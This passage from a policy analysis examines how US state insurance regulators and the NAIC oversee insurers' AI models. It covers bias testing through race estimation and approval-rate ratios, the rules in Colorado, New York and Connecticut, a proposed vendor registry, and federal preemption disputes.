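The other approach is to test outcomes by comparing how often an insurer approves people from different groups, what it charges them or how often it pays their claims. Liu told the July meeting that bias was the risk most on his mind, and that it becomes easier to miss as models become more complex. In Exhibit C, insurers discuss how they test a model's outputs, including for unfair discrimination, but regulators do not explicitly request the results, so an insurer could describe a test fully and honestly without reporting that its model had failed.

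#### Estimating race from a name and address

Many insurers don't record their customers' race, so they would have to estimate it before testing for racial differences. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed to study health care. It estimates a person's race from census data on the racial makeup of people who share their surname and people who live in their area. A later version also uses first names.

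Suppose, ignoring all other groups for simplicity, that 40% of Americans with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is:

(0.4 × 3) / ((0.4 × 3) + (0.6 × 1)) = 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67

The address raises the probability from 40% to 67%. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

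When the insurer calculates approval rates, it can count this applicant as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white applicant, rather than deciding that the person is Black. This can give a useful estimate for thousands of people, even though it would be a poor way to identify any one person's race.

#### A test of approval rates

Suppose a life insurer tests a model this way and finds that it approved 90% of white applicants and 72% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white rate is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is generally evidence of an adverse effect on the group with the lower rate. The insurer's ratio is exactly at that threshold. People often apply the guideline to other kinds of decisions, but it concerns employment, so it does not settle whether an insurer has broken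 the law.

The ratio is quite different if the insurer counts rejections instead of approvals. It rejected 28% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, so Black applicants were 2.8 times as likely to be rejected. Both calculations are correct, and a company that can choose which one to report will probably prefer the approval ratio.

The ratio is also less certain when there are fewer applicants. If the insurer knew everyone's race and had 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.77 to 0.84. With only 50 in each group, it would run from about 0.66 to 0.97, so a small insurer might be unable to tell a serious problem from a minor one.

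The next step is to allow for legitimate differences in risk. Suppose the insurer divides the applicants by medical risk and gets these results.

| Medical risk | White applicants | Approved | Black applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 800 | 760 (95%) | 600 | 480 (80%) |
| Higher | 200 | 140 (70%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 1,000 | 720 (72%) |

More of the Black applicants are in the higher-risk category, which explains part of the gap. If the insurer had approved Black applicants at the same rates as white applicants with the same medical risk, it would have approved 850 of them (600 × 0.95 + 400 × 0.70). It approved 720. Medical risk therefore explains 50 of the 180 missing approvals and leaves 130 unexplained.

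The adjusted ratio is 720 / 850, or about 0.85. An insurer that applied the four-fifths line mechanically would pass, even though it couldn't yet explain why 130 people in every 1,000 had missed out. Some of the reasons might be legitimate, such as applicants requesting more coverage than their income could justify. A real test would use regression to allow for many such factors at once.

Approval rates don't help evaluate a pricing model that accepts everyone. The insurer could instead compare the share of each group's premiums that it pays back in claims. Suppose Black policyholders pay an average of $1,000 and receive $600 in claims, while white policyholders pay $900 and receive $630. The insurer returns 60% of premiums to Black policyholders and 70% to white policyholders, so the difference in claims doesn't explain why Black policyholders pay more.

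#### Which differences are legitimate

The hardest part of the test is deciding which factors to adjust for. If an insurer adjusts for everything its model uses, it may hide a problem in one of those inputs. In the example, the insurer might have measured medical risk with a vendor's score based on past health care spending. People who struggle to get care can have low spending despite poor health, or high spending because they waited until they needed a hospital. Adjusting for that score would build its errors into the test.

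In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this kind of error in a widely used commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

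The algorithm predicted costs reasonably well for both groups, so a company could have documented its accuracy, monitored it for drift and found nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem because they had patients' race and separate information about their health. This is strong evidence that a well-run model can treat a group unfairly without the company noticing. But the study covered one algorithm, from several years ago, and does not show how common the problem is among insurers' current models.

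It is also unclear how well good governance documents predict fair outcomes. Imsirovic observed that early adopters of AI had more time to build governance frameworks and tend to have higher ratings. Those ratings measure financial strength, though, and a financially strong insurer can still treat some customers badly. Regulators could test this directly by comparing insurers' answers to Exhibit B with outcomes, such as the share of denied claims that the insurers reverse on appeal. The pilot's published objectives do not include such a comparison.

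#### Errors in the estimates

Mistakes in estimating race can hide a real difference. Suppose the true approval rates are 72% and 90%, but the insurer sorts people into two equal groups and puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. If these mistakes have nothing to do with who gets approved, the apparent rates are:

Black applicants: (0.8 × 72%) + (0.2 × 90%) = 75.6%

White applicants: (0.8 × 90%) + (0.2 × 72%) = 86.4%

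The ratio rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, so the insurer appears to treat the groups more equally than it does. Using probabilities as weights may not solve this. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) found that errors in these estimates are often related to the outcome being studied, which generally makes disparities look smaller.

Errors in estimating race can also exaggerate a difference in approval rates. A Black applicant with a common surname who lives in a mostly white, wealthy suburb will probably count mostly as white. If such applicants are more likely to get approved, leaving them out makes the Black approval rate look lower than it is. An insurer that recorded race with customers' permission could avoid much of this error, but some people would refuse to answer, and others might suspect that the answer would affect their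 price.

#### Legal difficulties

In most states, unfair discrimination law doesn't clearly require equal average results for different racial groups. So a ratio of 0.80 would give an examiner reason to investigate, but usually wouldn't prove a violation.

An insurer that finds a racial gap in approvals cannot fix it by lowering the approval standard only for Black applicants, because the law forbids using race to make decisions. It could instead remove or correct the input that causes the gap, or choose another model that predicts risk about as well with a smaller gap.

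Companies may also hesitate to test at all, since a plaintiff's lawyer might obtain a bad result and use it in court. Regulators could reduce this reluctance by requiring every company to test, so that looking for problems would not put a company at a disadvantage.

### Colorado, New York and Connecticut

Colorado has the strongest legal basis for testing outcomes. Its 2021 law covers insurers' use of external consumer data, and of algorithms and models that rely on such data. Under that law, unfair discrimination includes a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group that exceeds the data's reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses. An insurer can therefore defend a difference in outcomes only to the extent that it can show the difference reflects risk. The law does not require insurers to ask customers their race.

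The state's insurance division has to turn this into detailed rules for each kind of insurance. Its first regulation, on life insurers' governance, took effect in 2023 and was extended to private car insurance and health benefit plans in October 2025. The regulation requires insurers to have a documented framework for finding and correcting unfair discrimination, so it still mainly produces evidence about controls.

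In September 2023 the division also published a draft testing rule for life insurers. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums. A statistically significant difference of at least five percentage points in approval rates would lead to further tests of the data behind the difference. The 18-point gap in the earlier example would qualify. According to an early 2024 article on JD Supra, Colorado was expected to adopt further testing requirements, but as of October 2025 the division had not made this rule final. Colorado's experience suggests that regulators find it easier to agree on governance than on a numerical test.

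New York's Department of Financial Services took a different approach by issuing a circular letter, which works much like a bulletin. Bailey (2024) reported in *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* that the proposed version covered governance and fairness testing of predictive models and variables. The department issued the final version, Circular Letter No. 7, in July 2024. Imsirovic still included it among the US materials for his August 2026 talk.

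The letter covers underwriting and pricing with AI systems or external consumer data. An insurer should first check whether using them has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should establish whether there is a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect. Even if there is, it should look for another variable or method that would meet its legitimate needs with a smaller effect. It should test before use and regularly afterward.

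The letter lists the ratio of approval rates as one of several possible measures but doesn't set a passing number. In the example, a New York insurer would have to explain the gap and look for a better model even though its adjusted ratio was 0.85. This requires more of the company than a fixed threshold would, but two insurers could reach different conclusions about whether an alternative was good enough. The letter also doesn't cover claims, so insurers wouldn't have to run these tests on a model that recommends denying claims.

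In February 2024, Connecticut replaced an earlier notice about big data with a bulletin that adopted the broader expectations for AI in the NAIC's Model Bulletin. Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) described this as a departure from the department's focus on big data and asked whether it was a softer stance. Connecticut did keep an annual certification, which the Model Bulletin does not require, and it now proposes to add continuing tests.

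The proposal that Rodriguez reported on December 4, 2026, would require ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. It was still a proposal at that date, so the 2024 bulletin continued to set out the department's expectations. Including claims would be an advantage over New York's letter, because a customer can get a fair price and later be unfairly denied a claim. The requirement to halt unauthorized actions would also go further than the Supplement's question on reversibility, because the company would need a working control, not just a way to assess the risk.

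Ongoing testing may not reveal unfair treatment. An insurer could test a claims model every month for accuracy and drift without comparing how it treats different groups. Connecticut's tests could show whether consumers are treated fairly, which the Supplement leaves open, only if insurers compared outcomes across groups and examiners saw the results.

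## What a voluntary questionnaire can unify without new law

An insurer could give Connecticut and Florida identical answers to the Supplement and still face different obligations in the two states. If Connecticut adopts its proposal, the insurer will have to keep testing the AI it uses there for underwriting and claims, while Florida has only general insurance law to apply.

A "unified" approach could mean that states ask insurers the same questions, judge the answers by the same standards, or impose the same legal duties. The Supplement provides only common questions, and these can differ between states once examiners edit them.

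Suppose a home insurer uses a vendor's roof-condition score to decide whom to insure. It tells Iowa and Virginia that its contract forbids independent testing, so it relies on the vendor's own accuracy report. Examiners in both states get the same facts in the same part of the form, but version 5.0 has no criterion for how much testing of a vendor's model is enough. Iowa might accept the vendor's report, while Virginia might want the insurer to renegotiate the contract. If the insurer refused, Virginia would need authority under its own statutes to compel it.

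States' legal requirements can also diverge while regulators work on common questions. California has finalized a rule that will require insurers to assess how AI, climate risks, cyber threats and other challenges could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). Exhibit B has a question on the same subject but does not require insurers to make that assessment.

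Regulators have sometimes agreed on how to evaluate insurers' submissions without new legislation. An insurer that wants to raise premiums on long-term care policies in many states can submit its request to a joint team of state actuaries, who advise the states, but each state makes its own decision. In December 2025 the NAIC limited these joint reviews to a single method, based on Minnesota's, and dropped an alternative from Texas, according to Sidley's *Regulatory Update*.

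A comparable step for AI might be an agreed way to check whether human reviewers catch a model's mistakes. Regulators would probably find this harder to agree on, because the long-term care team handles one kind of request, while the Supplement covers everything from advertising to reinsurance. But they could go at least somewhat beyond shared questions without new legislation.

### What a vote to adopt would change

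If the NAIC adopts the Supplement, the vote will not oblige any department to use it. Even a commissioner who votes for it could choose never to send it to an insurer. Hilton reported that regulators have described it as another option for examinations.

The questionnaire might need further votes after the Working Group's. In March 2026, another group under the same parent committee approved a proposed portal for reporting cyberattacks, and the parent committee approved it in April. In August it still needed approval from the NAIC's Executive Committee, according to NAIC minutes. A questionnaire costs less than a computer system and could be approved faster.

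Adopting the questionnaire would not change the examination handbooks. Version 5.0 states that nothing in its guidance on materiality or risk assessment supersedes the financial examiners' handbook, so an examiner who found a conflict should follow the handbook. Other NAIC groups maintain the handbooks, and adding the AI questions to one of them would take a separate decision. Sidley describes two examples from late 2025. Regulators who had written best practices for reviewing corporate restructurings referred them to the group in charge of the Financial Analysis Handbook. Another group published a draft chapter for the Market Regulation Handbook on pharmacy benefit managers, which run drug benefits for health plans.

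Adding the questions to the financial examiners' handbook would give them more weight. The NAIC accredits insurance departments that meet its standards for solvency regulation, and under those standards a department's examinations should generally follow that handbook. All fifty states are accredited and have good reason to remain so. Market conduct examiners don't have the same incentive, because accreditation covers solvency.

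The table shows how much each state could still decide if the NAIC adopted version 5.0 unchanged.

| Subject | What would be common | What each state would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | A standard text | Whether to send it, to whom, and what to add or delete |
| Materiality | A definition | The dollar threshold, or whether to accept the company's |
| Generalized linear models | A separate column | Whether to ask anything further about them |
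| High-risk models | A list of details to request | Whether to accept the company's own risk ratings |
| Adequate governance | Nothing | What is good enough, and what to do if a company falls short |

An insurer could prepare its answers to the standard text in advance, but it could not know how any particular department would judge them.

### Whether one state can rely on another's findings

The Supplement lets a regulator accept an answer that an insurer has already given to another state. It has no similar provision for accepting another state's conclusions, and the form has no place for an examiner to record whether the insurer's controls were adequate.

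States can already rely on one another's solvency examinations. Under the NAIC's model law on examinations, a commissioner may accept a financial examination report from an insurer's home state if that state's department is accredited. So if Iowa examined a life insurer based there and found its controls over a reserving model sound, the other states where the company sells policies could accept Iowa's report. They might learn little about the model, though, because a published report can leave out controls that caused no concern.

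Relying on another state's market conduct findings is harder, because a finding that an insurer complied with Iowa's claims law doesn't establish that it complied with Florida's. States do cooperate on market conduct work, and the tentative agenda for the NAIC's *2026 Fall National Meeting* (2026) lists collaborative examinations as one reason for holding a closed session.

The same model can also perform differently in two states. Suppose a claims model was trained mostly on hail damage, and it estimates repair costs accurately in Iowa but too low after a hurricane in Florida. Florida could reasonably rely on Iowa's finding that independent staff validate the company's models, but not on its finding that customers receive enough money to repair their homes. Common questions make it easier for Florida to decide which findings to rely on, because it can see which facts Iowa collected.

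### The dispute over a model law

Giving insurers the same legal duties in every state would require legislation in each one, which the NAIC usually proposes through a model law. On May 12, 2025, the Working Group asked for public comment on whether to write a model law for AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. The law was likely to focus on governance, transparency and accountability. Regulators also wanted to know whether it should cover every line of insurance, whether it should include vendors' systems, and how it should treat small companies.

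Insurers, health care providers, trade groups, technology companies and consultants were among those who gave their views at a meeting in Minneapolis on August 12. The consumer representatives on the panel supported a model law that would set a minimum standard across the states, and asked for consumer protection as a fourth element. Other supporters hoped a model law would make rules more uniform and cover vendors directly.

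Many participants thought a law would be premature. They wanted regulators to identify a problem before drafting a solution, and some thought the Model Bulletin and existing statutes made legislation unnecessary. Some insurers, trade groups and insurance technology companies preferred to rely on existing law, such as the rules on unfair trade practices. Opponents also doubted that a statute could keep up with AI. Several participants advised the Working Group to use its limited time on the questionnaire instead.

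It is reasonable to ask regulators to find a gap in existing law before adopting a new one, but they then have to look for gaps. Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania hoped that the pilot would help find them, yet none of its five published objectives is to identify harm that existing law can't address. States could complete the pilot successfully, with a clearer form and better-trained examiners, and still know little more about whether they need a model law.

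Regulators had still made no decision by November 2025. Formal work on a model law would start with a request for model law development, which the NAIC's Executive Committee has to approve. Sidley reports that the committee approved one in December 2025 for changes to the model act on insurance holding companies. No similar request for AI appears in records found up to December 5, 2026.

The NAIC's procedures also reserve model laws for subjects that need a uniform national standard and that members will commit significant resources to supporting. Regulators who disagree about proxy discrimination might struggle to agree on a standard, let alone campaign for it in fifty state legislatures.

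Even a successful model law can leave states with different rules. The NAIC adopted its Insurance Data Security Model Law in 2017. Michael Peterson of Virginia told the NAIC's technology committee that by April 2026, 28 jurisdictions had passed versions of the law's section on notifying regulators of cyberattacks. The requirements varied enough that regulators proposed a reporting portal with a single form covering every jurisdiction's variations. States thus enacted the duty to report cyberattacks before they began working on a common form, whereas they are writing the AI form without having agreed on the duty behind it.

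### Vendors outside the regulators' reach

A law that applied only to insurers would not directly cover many of the companies that build insurers' models. Insurance departments license insurers and agents, but a software company that sells a roof score may not need an insurance license. The Supplement's questions about vendors therefore go to the insurer, which may not know the answers.

Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer, Rhode Island's insurance regulator, asked at an NAIC meeting on privacy in August 2026 how regulators could place requirements directly on service providers they had no authority over. Wes Bissett, who represents independent insurance agents, replied that legislatures could give enforcement powers to attorneys general, insurance departments or other regulators.

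The NAIC's Third-Party Data and Models Working Group, chaired by Jason Lapham of Colorado, is trying to reach vendors without waiting for legislatures. Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote its first draft, which covered all lines of insurance, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025). The draft would have required vendors to register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their products, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. The requirement would have applied to pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection and health insurers' reviews of treatment.

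Commenters questioned whether states had authority to regulate vendors directly, and warned that mandatory registration could raise costs and discourage innovation. In March 2026 the group said it wanted transparency rather than a full licensing system, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). It intended to keep registration but was willing to discuss narrowing it.

#### The July 2026 draft

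The new version, published on July 8 in the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is much narrower. It covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, and vendors would voluntarily join a shared registry that the NAIC would host.

A vendor would first describe its ownership, its responsible officers and how it governs its data and models. It would document a model's assumptions, limitations and validation. It would also identify the insurers that have bought its products and explain how consumers can see and correct their records. By registering, it would commit to answering regulators' questions within set times. Each year a senior leader would attest that the governance program was effective and that the vendor's products complied with insurance law wherever insurers used them. The vendor would also have to report material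 changes to a model, including its retirement.

This could save a lot of repetition. If 25 insurers used the same roof score in 20 states, regulators might otherwise ask insurers to explain it 500 times, and many insurers would have to pass the question to the vendor. Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania told the August meeting that insurers don't have access to vendors' data sets and model details, and he wanted regulators to be able to get that information directly. The customer list would also show regulators how many insurers depended on one product.

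Insurers would remain responsible for their own compliance. They would still have to validate a vendor's model on their own business and keep contracts that give them and regulators access to the necessary information.

#### How voluntary it is

Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute asked in July what would encourage vendors to register, and why registration should not be mandatory if it was so useful. Lapham expected the encouragement to come from insurers, which might prefer registered vendors. Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association doubted in August that registration would be voluntary in practice. She did not want insurers to lose a valuable tool because its vendor declined to register or disclose trade secrets.

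Her concern has a basis in the draft. A vendor may stay out of the registry, but if a regulator asks for a model that an insurer uses, either the insurer or the vendor must file it. If the vendor withholds the information, the regulator may prohibit insurers from using the model in that state. But the draft can't create that power, and it leaves states' filing requirements unchanged. A department would need authority for a ban under existing state law, probably from its power over the insurer's rates or underwriting.

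The July draft received 11 comment letters, down from 23 for the earlier draft. Much of the criticism concerned the annual attestation. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which sells property analytics, supported most of the framework but said that a vendor can't certify compliance in every state because it doesn't control how an insurer uses its score. For example, an insurer might be allowed to use a roof score as one factor in a price but not as the only reason to cancel a policy. Wanchin Chou of Connecticut replied that vendors should take responsibility for what they build because they have staff that regulators lack. Rehor accepted that a vendor could attest to the product it licensed. That would be a sensible compromise, since each company would attest only to what it controls.

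Rehor also wanted written notice and time to correct a problem before a state banned a model. Other commenters asked for an objective definition of a material change or thought the framework duplicated existing filings. Lindsey Klarkowski of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wanted regulators to find out what was already working in the states before adding to it.

States classify vendors differently. Commissioner Ommen said vendors in Iowa file as "advisory organizations," a category he thinks doesn't fit them, and that he has to decide whether to revoke those registrations or find an alternative. Arizona has created a category for data and model vendors. Mary Block of Vermont reminded attendees that the project began because insurers and vendors had complained about the lack of a uniform framework.

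McKenney argued for a voluntary registry because new laws might not be uniform, whereas regulators could set up the registry themselves and work together. The history of the data security law supports his argument. But a registry would be least useful for the vendors that chose not to join, and they might be the ones with the weakest documentation. Eric Ellsworth, the consumer advocate, asked what would happen if a vendor had no documentation or controls. Lapham said registration would presumably depend on having them, but acknowledged the draft did not address the problem.

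#### Confidentiality and the latest status

State law would also limit who could see the registry's contents. The NAIC is not subject to open records laws, but a state that receives a document from the registry may be. If a vendor marked information confidential, the NAIC would therefore share it only with states that have the authority to protect it. Regulators in two states reviewing the same roof score could have different access to its documentation, and some states might need new statutes to get the full file.

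The NAIC would also have to protect the registry from intruders. It had a cybersecurity event in the summer of 2026. Afterward, the technology committee's chair, Michael Yaworsky of Florida, asked for a security review of the planned reporting portal. Vendors could reasonably ask for a similar review of the registry before they put trade secrets in one place.

Regulators have not decided how far they would share their work on vendors. Raymond Guzman of Maryland asked in July whether a state would be able to see how other states had responded to a vendor's filing, so that it could tell whether their concerns applied to it too. Lapham was not sure. The group also had not settled whether NAIC staff would judge the quality of a vendor's governance or just check that the vendor had submitted the documents.

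Much of the AI in the Supplement would remain outside the registry. Vendors whose software recommends denying medical treatment or estimates car repairs for claims departments would have no reason to register. Lapham described the July draft as a first phase and said other insurance functions could follow.

After the August meeting, the drafters planned to revise the framework and hoped it would be ready for adoption at the Fall National Meeting. A search up to December 5, 2026 found no later draft and no record of a vote.

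### The federal threat to state AI rules

President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome," according to Levy (2026) in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*. It also told the Commerce Department to list problematic rules and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Many insurance laws could fit that description, but the order does not exempt insurance by name.

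An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court to strike it down. The McCarran-Ferguson Act gives state insurance laws unusual protection against such challenges. Under the act, a federal statute does not override a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance unless the federal statute "specifically relates to the business of insurance." The act also largely shields such state laws from the argument that they burden interstate commerce, one of the order's grounds for challenging AI laws.

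The examination statutes behind the Supplement should qualify for this protection because their purpose is plainly to regulate insurance. A general state AI law that covers employers, banks and insurers probably would not. Requiring vendors to register would be a harder case. Courts have distinguished the business of insurance, which centers on the relationship between insurer and policyholder, from insurers' other activities. A state could argue that a pricing model is close to that relationship, but it would be regulating a software supplier.

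The NAIC's lobbying paper opposes a moratorium on state AI rules. McCarran-Ferguson gives NAIC members a strong starting position for that argument, but Congress could still remove the act's protection by passing a statute that expressly covers insurance.

The draft bill that two House members released on June 4, 2026, would threaten insurance regulators less than a broad moratorium would. Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed to bar states from passing laws aimed at the development of AI models, but to let them regulate how people use AI (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*). For example, a state could not require an AI company to test a model before releasing it to the public.

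Most of the Supplement concerns how insurers use models, such as whether a model's output can decide a claim. But many insurers build their own pricing models, and Exhibit C includes questions about how they validated a model before using it. An insurer might argue that a state law requiring such validation regulates a model's development rather than its use. The argument seems weak, since the insurer would be using the model on its own customers, though the final wording of a federal law could strengthen it.

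The technology industry's main trade group praised the draft, but the advocacy group Public Citizen objected that it would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to act. Levy reported that key members of both parties had criticized it severely. By mid-June the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state or withhold money under the executive order, and state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. Searches up to December 5, 2026 found no report that Congress had passed the House proposal.

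The Supplement's modest legal status is an advantage in this dispute. It creates no new duty for a court to strike down, and examiners who use it rely on statutes much older than the argument over AI. A model law on AI would give regulators clearer powers but would also be a much more obvious target for the task force. A governor worried about losing broadband money might hesitate to sign one even if the state's lawyers expected to win in court.
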